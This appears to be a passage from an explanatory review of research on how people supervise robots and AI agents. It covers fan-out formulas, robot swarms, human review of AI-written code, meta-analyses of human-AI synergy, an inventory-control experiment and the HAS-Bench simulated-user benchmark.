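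Switching between agents also takes time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. Suppose an interaction takes 30 seconds with one robot and five seconds more for each robot added. With four robots it takes 45 seconds, and the formula gives 1 + 120/45, or about 3.7, so the person can't keep up with all four. The fan-out is 3, although a test with one robot would have predicted 5. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) therefore adds measures of how people divide their attention, including how long they take to choose a robot and how often they choose the one that most needs help.

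A high fan-out isn't always desirable. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search buildings for simulated bombs, alone or in pairs. People working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active and found 5 bombs each, against 2.19 robots and 3.56 bombs per person in the pairs. The difference in bombs found was not statistically significant. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* concludes that lower fan-out need not mean lower performance, but with only eight people working alone, the trial could easily have missed a real loss. There is better evidence that lower fan-out leaves people with spare attention. In a harder version of the task, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone.

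### One supervisor and 200 searchers

In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) put one person in charge of 200 simulated robots, far more than anyone could direct individually. In ten-minute trials, the robots searched a wilderness for five missing people, each with ten backpack items scattered nearby as clues. The supervisor also had to sort the items the robots found into real clues and irrelevant objects.

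The researchers compared three ways of adjusting the robots' autonomy:

- Agents adjust: the robots chose where to search, and a group of them began a close search whenever the supervisor confirmed a clue.
- Supervisor adjusts: robots changed their level of autonomy only when the supervisor told them to. Hardin and Goodrich call this adjustable autonomy, a narrower meaning than the usual one.
- Mixed initiative: either side could start a change. Robots followed the supervisor's orders but chose a new area themselves when they finished.

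In the first experiment, 12 people did four trials each, with either 200 or 400 irrelevant objects on the map. The extra objects slowed the supervisors' sorting, but neither the workload nor the type of control made a significant difference to finding the missing people.

The second experiment had 18 people and 72 trials. The researchers slowed the robots and halved their chance of detecting an object at close range so that human judgement would matter more, and acknowledged that this made the search less realistic. Some supervisors also received a map of likely areas, one of which was wrong.

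| Result of the second experiment | Agents adjust | Supervisor adjusts | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | almost 90% | below 55% | 63% |
| Searchers' time spent idle | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Average time to classify an item, in simulator steps | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Mixed initiative gave the highest probability of success, about 57%, and the agents-adjust scheme gave the lowest. This measure combines where the missing people were likely to be with where the robots searched. Mixed initiative and supervisor control tied for the most people found, while the agents-adjust scheme found significantly fewer. Concentrating on the right places helped more than covering the most ground.

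The map of likely areas made little difference. Supervisors who had it often sent robots from far away when closer ones were free, which may have cancelled out its benefit. The results also cannot be used to compare teams with and without a human, because a person classified the clues in all three schemes.

One person could supervise 200 robots because most of them could keep searching without instructions and the supervisor could direct them in groups. The fan-out formula still applies to any robot that stops and waits for individual help. If all 200 had needed 30 seconds of help each, the supervisor would have taken 100 minutes to help them all once.

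### When the work is interdependent

The searchers could work side by side with little coordination. In their 2012 paper *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues studied a task in which the players depend more on each other. In their simulation, Blocks World for Teams, a person and a software agent fetch coloured blocks from different rooms and deliver them in a required order. The players can't see each other, and only one can be in a room at a time.

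The researchers raised the agent's autonomy in steps, from the person making its decisions to the agent making all of them itself, without adding matching support for coordination. As autonomy rose, the person had less work to do for the agent but also knew less about what it was doing. For example, if the next block must be red, two players who don't know each other's plans may both fetch a red one, wasting one of the trips. Eventually, raising autonomy further made the team's performance worse.

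A fan-out calculation would favour the most autonomous agent, since it needs no instructions and can work indefinitely without attention. But the formula doesn't include how the person's own work depends on knowing which block the agent is carrying.

*Coactive Design*, a 2014 paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, sets out a method for finding such dependences. The designer lists the steps of a task and the abilities each step requires. A table then shows whether each person or agent who might perform a step can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, or needs help. It also shows whether the other team members must help, could usefully help or can't. From this, the designer works out what the team members need to observe about each other, what they need to predict and when they need to be able to give directions.

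For the delivery of a red block, the interdependence table would show that the agent can do the job alone but the team would work faster if the agent announced its choice. The announcement would take a little of the person's attention but save a trip. Under fan-out, any use of the person's attention counts as a drawback, whereas the table shows which uses the team needs. The table doesn't give a maximum team size, so a designer would want both measures.

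### When a later command is better

Neglect can even improve a robot swarm's performance. Each robot follows simple rules based on the positions and movements of its neighbours, and the group takes time to settle after a command. If the operator gives a new command too early, it can disrupt a formation before it is complete. Walker and colleagues described this benefit of waiting in 2012 as neglect benevolence.

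Waiting to send a command can save time even without a disrupted formation. Suppose a swarm is heading for a point 100 metres away, and its speed in metres per minute always equals the number of metres left. The operator now wants it to stop at 50 metres. If the operator sends the command immediately, the swarm slows to 50 metres a minute, keeps slowing as it approaches, and takes about 138 seconds to get within five metres of the new goal. If the operator waits 42 seconds, the swarm travels faster because it is still heading for the 100-metre point, and the command stops it as it reaches 50 metres.

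The best time to give a command is harder to see with real swarms. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015), Nagavalli and colleagues asked people to choose when to switch a swarm from one formation to another. People learned to switch close to the best time, and they performed better when a display showed how far the robots had converged.

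The model from Electric Elves assumes that the loss from waiting never shrinks as the wait gets longer, and the extended fan-out formula counts waiting as a loss. An operator who follows either one can interrupt a swarm that is still settling and make the result worse, so a fast response is not always a sign of good supervision.

### Coding agents and the time needed for review

People who supervise several coding agents now face many of the same delays. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Eight typically ran three. Errors and requests for clarification were the events the developers most often missed, which left agents waiting for an answer. Most developers divided the work so that agents wouldn't edit the same code. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer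 than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, records what each agent has done and signals when an agent needs attention. Sixteen other developers, most fairly new to parallel agents, used it for one 20-minute project and worked without it on another. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25 and the average number of finished tasks from 4.19 to 5.69 out of six. Tasks finished per minute rose by 63%. The developers did not report significantly more control over the agents or significantly more success in redirecting them.

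These figures leave out a large part of the job, because neither condition required the developers to review or merge code. If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of instructions, the formula gives a fan-out of 5. If the person must also spend ten minutes reviewing the result before the agent continues, the fan-out falls to 1 + 20/15, or about 2.3. A developer who runs five such agents will have to leave some waiting or accept some work without proper review.

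He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem across a whole company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

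By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. This increase, measured among the 564 developers with at least three active months, includes the effects of company-wide changes as well as AI tools. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of AI use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the causal effect remains uncertain.

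The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Early period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | about 2 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

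If the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the share with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, the number with human comments grew about 1.7 times. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about 11% more pull requests on average. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in the individual records, where the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

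One would expect this if careful review limited how fast work could pass. But the company's output kept growing because it let more code through with automated review or a silent approval. Human review limited how much code people examined closely, but not how much the company merged. AI-authored pull requests that went to a human took about 20% longer from first review to merge than comparable ones by the same developers.

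*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to agents more extensively than any other part of supervision. Some had models from different companies check each other's code. Some read the result themselves after several rounds of automated review, because people and agents catch different kinds of error.

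If that is right, replacing human review with automated review should let some errors through, but He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, so they can't show how much of the missing human review was necessary. The company could find out by having experienced reviewers count the serious faults in a random sample of automatically approved changes.

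## Comparing teams with and without the human

He and colleagues could not tell how much the missing human review mattered, because the company never ran the same work with and without reviewers. An experiment can make that comparison. The fullest version has three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI.

Experimenters should assign people to conditions at random, because people who choose for themselves may differ in skill. In a recent experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an AI agent made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. But those who declined the agent had less experience on average, as Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* points out, so the agent may account for little of the difference.

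### Three contrasts from the same three scores

Write H for the average score of people alone, A for the AI alone and T for the two together. The three comparisons defined at the start are then

augmentation = T − H

effect of human involvement = T − A

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, discuss an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people saw an AI's prediction for each case and then gave their own answer. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for every task. Two of the tasks gave these results:

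| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Effect of human involvement | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A company that compared its staff's accuracy before and after buying the software would measure only the 14-point gain.

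Someone deciding how much autonomy to give an AI needs T − A, because the alternative to keeping the person is the AI working alone. Augmentation is the right contrast when deciding whether to give a person the AI as a tool, or when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Synergy matters when the person alone, the AI alone and the two together are all options. Suppose people score 90 alone, the AI scores 60 and the two together score 80. The effect of human involvement is +20, so removing the human would be a mistake. Synergy is −10 because people score higher alone than with the AI, so the best choice is to remove the AI.

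(Vaccaro and her co-authors call T − A "AI augmentation", which is easy to confuse with augmentation of the human.)

The hotel-review participants could have scored 73% by copying the AI every time. Where they lost accuracy can be estimated by assuming that their errors and the AI's were independent, and that the final answer was right when both were right and wrong when both were wrong. Under these assumptions, exactly one of the two was right on about 48% of the reviews. The AI was right in 69% of those cases, but the participants' final answers were right in only about 60%. In the bird task, exactly one was right in about 36% of cases. Participants would have been right in 61% of those if they had always trusted themselves, but their final answers were right in about 86%.

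Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy isn't enough to make that judgement, because a figure such as 73% doesn't show which answers are wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a proof that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining human and AI answers uses only the overall accuracy of each.

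### Putting different experiments on one scale

Some experiments measure accuracy, others time or the quality of an essay. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, needs a common unit. Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples exaggerating the ratio. For two separate groups with N people in total, it is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9). If the hotel-review scores had a standard deviation of 8 points and there were 40 people in all, the four-point loss would give g = 0.98 × (−4/8) = −0.49. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For measures such as time or errors, where less is better, they reverse the sign.

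The same loss of four points would give a g of about −1 if the standard deviation were 4. A study of very similar people can therefore report a g further from zero than a study of a mixed group, even if including the human reduced the number of correct answers equally in both.

A comparison between two groups of people needs about 390 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as a g of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing people working with AI to the AI alone takes only about 200 people, if researchers can run the AI often enough to know its average almost exactly.

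### Why synergy looks slightly rarer than it is

Synergy compares the team's score with the higher of two measured averages, one for people alone and one for the AI alone. Both averages contain random error, so the higher one tends to be an overestimate. Suppose that people alone and the AI alone would both score 70% in the long run, and that each measured average has a standard error of 2 points. The higher of the two will then be about 71.1% on average. A team whose true score is also 70% will therefore appear about 1.1 points worse on average, although it is just as good.

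The bias disappears when one party is clearly better, because luck almost never changes which one scores higher. With 30 people in each condition and an AI average as uncertain as the human one, the bias lowers g by at most about 0.10. Comparing the team with AI alone avoids the bias because the choice of baseline doesn't depend on the results.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three conditions. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored it in several ways. The statistical model allowed the true effect to differ between experiments and accounted for the similarity of results from the same experiment.

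The pooled synergy was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, then, the combinations did worse than the better of the human and the AI. The results differed widely between groups of studies:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Augmentation | Effect of human involvement | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
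| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Choosing an answer or giving a number | 336 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended work | 34 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article from the researchers' own business school, summarises the finding as no improvement on the AI alone. But the estimated difference between human-AI teams and the AI alone was 0.30 in the teams' favour, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. The average human contribution could have been anything from nothing to a moderate gain, so the headline figure should not be read as evidence that people make AI worse.

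Even that average is a poor guide, because two thirds of the effect sizes come from tasks on which the AI was stronger than the human, and there adding the human lowered the result by about half a standard deviation (−0.53). The overall average is positive because of very large gains on the tasks where the AI was weak. An organisation whose agents outperform its staff should expect an effect closer to −0.53 than to 0.30, if its arrangement resembles those studied.

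The figures for creative work are encouraging, but they rest on only 34 effect sizes, and the interval for synergy includes zero. The difference in synergy between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, though the later figure is not clearly different from zero.

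Only three experiments, with four effect sizes, divided the work in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed on the rest. Together they scored 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This resembles a transfer-of-control strategy, in which the agent decides which cases to hand over. Under another division of the work, people edited summaries that an AI had written. These scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. Overall, adding a human had an effect size of 0.95, but four results are too few to show that dividing the work was the reason.

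The researchers estimated that 97.7% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error. Task type and relative strength explain part of it, but most remains unexplained, so the pooled average can't predict how a particular team will perform. They found signs that journals had favoured positive results on augmentation, but not on synergy, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

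### Newer studies with generative AI

The literature search for that meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, and most of the systems it covered were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) replaces the manual review with AI agents that find experiments, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and update the estimates as new papers appear. It covers only experiments in which people worked with generative AI, such as language models and image generators.

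The release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People did better with the AI than without it (augmentation 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (synergy −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The earlier meta-analysis found the same pattern, although it included almost none of these studies.

The synergy estimate comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, whereas the augmentation estimate draws on 451 experiments, which could qualify without testing the AI alone. Nearly nine in ten did not test it, so they cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 54 that did may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

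The new estimate of −0.35 is lower than the 2024 estimate of −0.23, but their intervals overlap, and removing eight outlying experiments changes the new estimate to −0.20. We therefore can't conclude that synergy has become harder to achieve.

The paper gives pooled estimates for augmentation and synergy but not for the comparison with AI alone, a secondary outcome. Since max(H, A) is never lower than A, the effect of human involvement in any experiment is at least as high as the synergy. In 2024 the pooled estimates of these two effects differed by about half a standard deviation and had opposite signs. The new result is therefore compatible with people having improved the AI's performance on average, made no difference to it or made it worse.

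Dividing the work between human and AI was associated with higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and higher synergy (p = 0.031). Explanations were associated with higher augmentation (p = 0.002), a link the 2024 analysis had not found. The researchers tested many such factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The researchers treat these results as ideas for future experiments.

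### What AI reviewers can get wrong

The agents began with 1,759 records, then followed citations backwards and forwards from each accepted paper until they had 15,495. One model read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another tried to obtain and read the full papers, kept 420 and extracted their data.

Each step can introduce a different kind of error. Following citations can miss a study in a field that has little contact with the fields already included. A wrong rejection at the abstract stage removes a paper before any agent has read its results. Papers the agents can't open may drop out, which favours freely available work. An agent extracting data may copy every number correctly but mistake the group that used an ordinary AI tool for the group that worked unaided. If it treats completion time as a score where higher is better, it turns a gain into a loss of the same size.

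Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step and had a model from another company check 30 more. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The disagreements over abstracts were borderline cases, and those over full papers occurred when the second model couldn't get the text. The second model found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. That is reassuring, but if the sample was random, the result would still be compatible with errors in almost 10% of papers. Two models can also make the same mistake, and the researchers call for larger checks by independent people.

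Manual reviews also contain mistakes. infoDOCKET's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that otto-SR, an automated system for reviewing medical research, found 96.7% of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for the usual human procedure, and extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7%. When its developers used it to redo and update 12 published reviews, two gained a statistically significant conclusion and one lost its significant conclusion. A few studies can therefore change a review's conclusion, and this risk is greater for the synergy estimate, which is based on 54 experiments, than for the augmentation estimate.

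Shared rules for this kind of work are only starting to appear. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports that companies marketed AI review tools heavily while guidelines for using them lagged behind.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

The result of a meta-analysis also depends on how researchers usually design the experiments it pools. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025, that most of the experiments behind the 2024 result gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI.

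They went back to all 74 papers and recorded what participants had experienced. In the typical study, people attended one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without finding out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had a condition with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session. None compared people who received feedback with people who didn't.

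Synergy was 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This may be because an explanation gives people something to check, while feedback lets them find out whether their checks work. Without feedback, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may persuade them.

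Only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that suit collaboration. The direction of the pattern did not change when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time. They still describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Learning can also improve a team without producing synergy. In three studies with records of individual trials, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, provided the task gave them useful signals. Learning to do this would move the hotel-review team from 69% towards 73%, where the human would have no effect. To exceed 73%, people would also have to learn which of the AI's answers are wrong.

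Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or ambiguous, which makes learning harder. A fire commander sees that a building burned down but not whether allocating the engines differently would have saved it.

### An inventory game with and without people

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested people and AI on a series of connected decisions. In their game, a shop sells one product and the player decides how much to order in each period. Orders may take time to arrive, storing unsold stock costs money, and customers who find the shelf empty don't come back for the item. The player's profit is

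Σ (p × units sold − h × units left over)

where p is the profit per unit and h the cost of holding a unit for one period. The researchers divide this by the profit from serving every customer with nothing ever left over. A score of 0.5 is thus half of an ideal that no player could realistically reach, and an overall loss counts as zero.

The game has two automated players. One is a standard formula from operations research. It estimates demand from past sales and orders enough to reach a target stock, assuming that demand is steady and every order arrives. The other is a language model that receives the formula's recommendation, the product description, and the date, and can override the recommendation. The main results use Gemini 3 Flash.

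In February 2026 the researchers reported a classroom experiment with 69 participants and three ways of taking part:

- Mode A: the person sees the formula's recommendation and places the order.
- Mode B: the person also sees the language model's recommendation and its reasons, then places the order.
- Mode C: the language model places the orders, and the person can give it written advice every four periods.

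Each participant was to play three products, one in each mode, with products and modes paired at random. Some didn't finish, which left 187 games. For the baselines, the researchers ran the formula once per product, since it always gives the same answer, and the language model 100 times per product.

| Mode | Score with the person | Same system without the person | Effect of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
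| A | 0.466 | 0.376 | +0.090 |
| B | 0.534 | 0.482 | +0.052 |
| C | 0.464 | 0.482 | −0.018 |

The gains in Mode A (p = 0.0098) and Mode B (p = 0.000009) are statistically significant. Baek and colleagues did not test the small loss in Mode C, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the true effect could be zero. They compared the modes using a regression that adjusts for differences between participants and between products, and found that Mode B beat Mode C by 0.072 (p = 0.00012). This is a marginal effect of giving the person more control, and it is larger than the total effect of having a person in Mode B.

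The comparison between B and C is relevant to autonomy. People helped when they decided every order, but probably not when they supervised an agent that made its own decisions. The researchers warn that a stronger model, or a better way of turning advice into orders, could narrow or reverse the difference.

The records of individual orders suggest how people helped. A quarter of the orders for one product, a pair of trousers, never arrived. The formula kept counting the lost shipments as stock on its way, and the language model didn't always detect the losses. Participants in Mode B ordered more than it recommended in the later periods. For a blazer, they ordered less than it recommended during the summer and more as autumn approached. An agent that wrote off lost shipments by itself would remove some of the human's advantage, so the +0.052 depends as much on this particular agent as on the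 people.

### Three products and many players

The other important limit is the number of products. The researchers built a benchmark of 1,320 inventory problems for testing the automated methods, but people played only three. The p-values account for chance differences between participants but not for differences between products. They give good reason to expect another class to do better in Mode B on the same three products, but much less reason to expect it on a fourth.

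The average combines results that differ by product. Baek and colleagues compared a typical person's score when working with the language model to the higher of that person's score in Mode A and the model's score alone. The estimated gain was 0.048 for swimwear, −0.012 for the blazer and 0.022 for the trousers, and only the swimwear estimate was clearly different from zero. Nobody in this comparison worked entirely unaided, because Mode A includes the formula.

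This individual comparison is stricter than comparing averages. Suppose half of the players score 0.4 alone, half score 0.6, and the AI scores 0.5. If the weak players copy the AI and the strong ones ignore it, the average with the AI is 0.55. That is higher than the 0.5 that the AI scores and the players average alone, but no player does better than the higher of their own solo score and the AI's score.

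A person can play a game for the first time only once, so the researchers couldn't observe the same person's score on a product both with and without the model. They instead proved a lower limit on the share of people who gain. To calculate it, they raised any Mode A score below the AI's score to match the AI's. If 70% of these adjusted scores are at or below some level, but only 40% of Mode B scores are, then at least 30% of people must have moved above that level. The lower limit is the largest such gap across all levels. It was 60.5% for swimwear, 30.2% for the blazer and 35.9% for the trousers.

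The theorem holds for whole populations, but each group here had only about 21 players. The largest gap between two small samples tends to overstate the true gap, just as the better of two averages tends to be too high. If no scores were tied, two groups of 21 drawn from the same population would show a largest gap of about 17 percentage points on average. The swimwear result is well above that. The other two results are weaker evidence than their percentages suggest.

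### From one adviser to a team that acts

Most of this evidence concerns one person and one AI that gives advice. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Usually, the cases came one at a time and didn't change while the person decided, and a mistake on one case didn't make the next one harder.

An accuracy score for separate cases may overstate the benefit of human involvement, because it leaves out the delays and idle engines that a fire commander can cause. It may also understate the benefit, because a commander can see how the engines' tasks fit together, while a person working with an adviser on separate cases has nothing to coordinate. The inventory game is closer to a commander's work because each order affects later ones, but it has only one agent and one product, and conditions don't worsen while the player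 hesitates.

Both meta-analyses require a score for people working alone, which also excludes many studies of agent teams. One person can't drive ten fire engines at once, so such a team has no H, and neither augmentation nor synergy can be calculated. T − A can still be measured, and the DEFACTO trial did so with three volunteers at three team sizes.

A larger trial would need to vary the number of agents and how much control the person has over them during the timed task. Three team sizes and three levels of control would make nine conditions. Detecting a small effect in every condition would take about 1,800 people if each took part in only one, and fewer if each took part in several. Simulated users would remove the need for participants, but the results would then show a language model's effect on the team, not a person's.

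## Benchmarks that vary how much the human takes part

A benchmark with simulated users keeps the agents' model, the tasks and the scoring the same and changes the human's role. Because a language model plays the human, researchers can do thousands of runs. The main comparison in HAS-Bench, which supplied the airline and research examples at the start, tested five models on 397 tasks, with and without a user, for a total of 3,970 runs. If each run with a user had taken a real person ten minutes, the comparison would have needed about 330 hours of volunteers' time.

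Simulated users also avoid a problem in the inventory game, where a person could play each product for the first time only once. A simulated user keeps no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can give it the same task under every condition. They can then see which individual tasks succeeded or failed because of the user's involvement, as well as how the average changed.

### How HAS-Bench works

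Wu and colleagues started with 2,749 tasks from two older benchmarks. The customer-service tasks came from *τ²-Bench*, and the others from a benchmark for teams of agents. Removing near-duplicates and tasks they couldn't score reliably left 301, which they adapted into 397: 94 in retail, 100 in telecom, 31 in airline service, 115 in coding, 30 in research and 27 in bargaining.

HAS-Bench adapts tasks to give the user something to contribute, such as a fact the agents can't look up, a requirement missing from the instructions or the authority to approve a payment. Language models then reviewed each task and were told to reject any that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically alone. This filter suits a test of collaboration, but it means that HAS-Bench estimates the human's effect on tasks where a human ought to matter and can't show how often a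 person would help with ordinary work.

The benchmark defines five levels of human participation, and Wu and colleagues tested three:

| Level | What the human does | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing | Yes |
| Minimal input | Answers at a few key points | No |
| Equal partnership | Gives information, reviews work and approves actions | Yes |
| Agent-assisted | Does the same and also takes the initiative | Coding and research only |
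| Human-driven | Directs the work throughout | No |

"Equal partnership" is a generous name for the level they tested, because the simulated user mainly responded when an agent asked for something.

The user can take part through three channels:

- Clarification supplies missing information, such as which cabin a traveller wants.
- Feedback evaluates something the agents have already produced, for example by pointing out that a draft is too informal.
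- Control determines whether and how an action goes ahead. Blocking a message before an agent sends it is control.

An agent opens a channel to the simulated user by calling a tool. The run pauses while the user replies, and the reply goes into the agent's memory. Because agents reach the user through tools, researchers can switch off one channel without changing the rest of the task. Under full automation, the agents have none of these tools, and their instructions don't mention a user they could ask.

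The benchmark measures outcomes by the share of tasks that meet every requirement, the average partial credit, the share that produce any usable result and the safety rate for protected actions. It measures collaboration by the share of steps the user took and by a language model's review of the record of each run. The model judges whether the agents' questions were precise and necessary, whether the agents acted on feedback within their next five steps and whether their requests for approval were justified.

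### What the simulated user changed

Equal partnership raised the share of completed tasks by 8.4 percentage points on average and partial credit by 11.5 points. The gains varied widely between models. The rescue rate in the last column is the share of tasks that failed under full automation but succeeded with the user.

| Model running the agents | Change in completed tasks | Change in partial credit | Rescue rate |
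|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 | +20.5 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +13.7 | +19.2 | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | +10.3 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | +7.0 | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0.5% |

These averages give each of the six domains equal weight, so the 30 research tasks count as much as the 115 coding tasks. GPT-4.1 gained 53 points in research, which pulls its average up. If every task counts equally, its gain is 12.8 points instead of 16.9.

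The share of steps the human takes is a poor predictor of how much performance improves. With Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, the simulated user took 41% of the steps on the coding tasks, but the agents produced a usable result in only 36% of runs and completed no more tasks than before. In research, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal for 87% of the tasks, but the user took only 11% of the steps, and none of the proposals met every requirement. Wu and colleagues describe this as finishing too early, without involving the user enough.

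Even GPT-4.1 acted on only about a fifth of the feedback it received in coding tasks, although its questions to the user scored 0.99 out of 1 for quality. Its requests for approval scored only 0.15 on whether they were justified. With the user's help, it still completed 13 percentage points more of the coding tasks than it did alone. A better-designed agent might get the same gain while interrupting the user far less often.

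Part of the gain comes from the user's information rather than the user's judgement, especially in the three customer-service domains, where the user holds key facts. A third condition could separate the two by running the agents alone with all of the user's facts in their instructions. The gain from adding those facts would measure the value of the information, and any further gain from adding the user would measure the value of the user's judgement, corrections and authority. HAS-Bench has no such condition, so its 8.4-point gain combines the two.

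### Why a rescue rate can mislead

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same rescue rate, but Claude's gain in completed tasks was more than three times as large. The rescue rate leaves out the tasks that succeeded under full automation and failed with the user. Wu and colleagues don't report that number for this comparison, but it follows from the figures they do report:

broken = successes alone + rescued − successes with the user

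For GPT-4.1, the calculation gives:

| Domain | Tasks | Successes alone | Rescued | Broken | Successes with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 24 | 9 | 60 |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 73 | 22 | 141 |

In the airline domain, the user rescued two of the 26 failures, a rescue rate of 7.7%. Four of the five tasks that had succeeded without the user failed with one, so the agents completed fewer tasks overall. Someone who saw only the rescue rate would conclude that the user had helped a little.

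DeepSeek-V3's research results are more extreme. It completed six of the 30 tasks alone and six with the user. Its rescue rate was 25%, so the six it completed with the user were all among the 24 it had failed alone, and with the user it failed all six tasks it had completed alone.

Let p be the share of tasks that the agents complete alone, r the rescue rate and b the share of their successes that the user breaks. Then

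effect of human involvement = (1 − p) × r − p × b

Over all 397 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents working alone succeeded at 22.7% (p). With human involvement, 23.8% of their failures became successes (r) and 24.4% of their successes became failures (b). Although these two rates were similar, the overall effect was positive because the agents working alone had many more failures than successes.

This matters because current agents are much more capable than any of the five models tested. If r and b stayed the same, the effect would fall to zero once the agents completed about 49% of the tasks alone. At 80%, it would be about −15 points. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, since a stronger agent may be better at both ignoring unhelpful input and using good input. Even so, the gain was measured with agents that fail three tasks in four, so it isn't evidence of a gain with agents that rarely fail.

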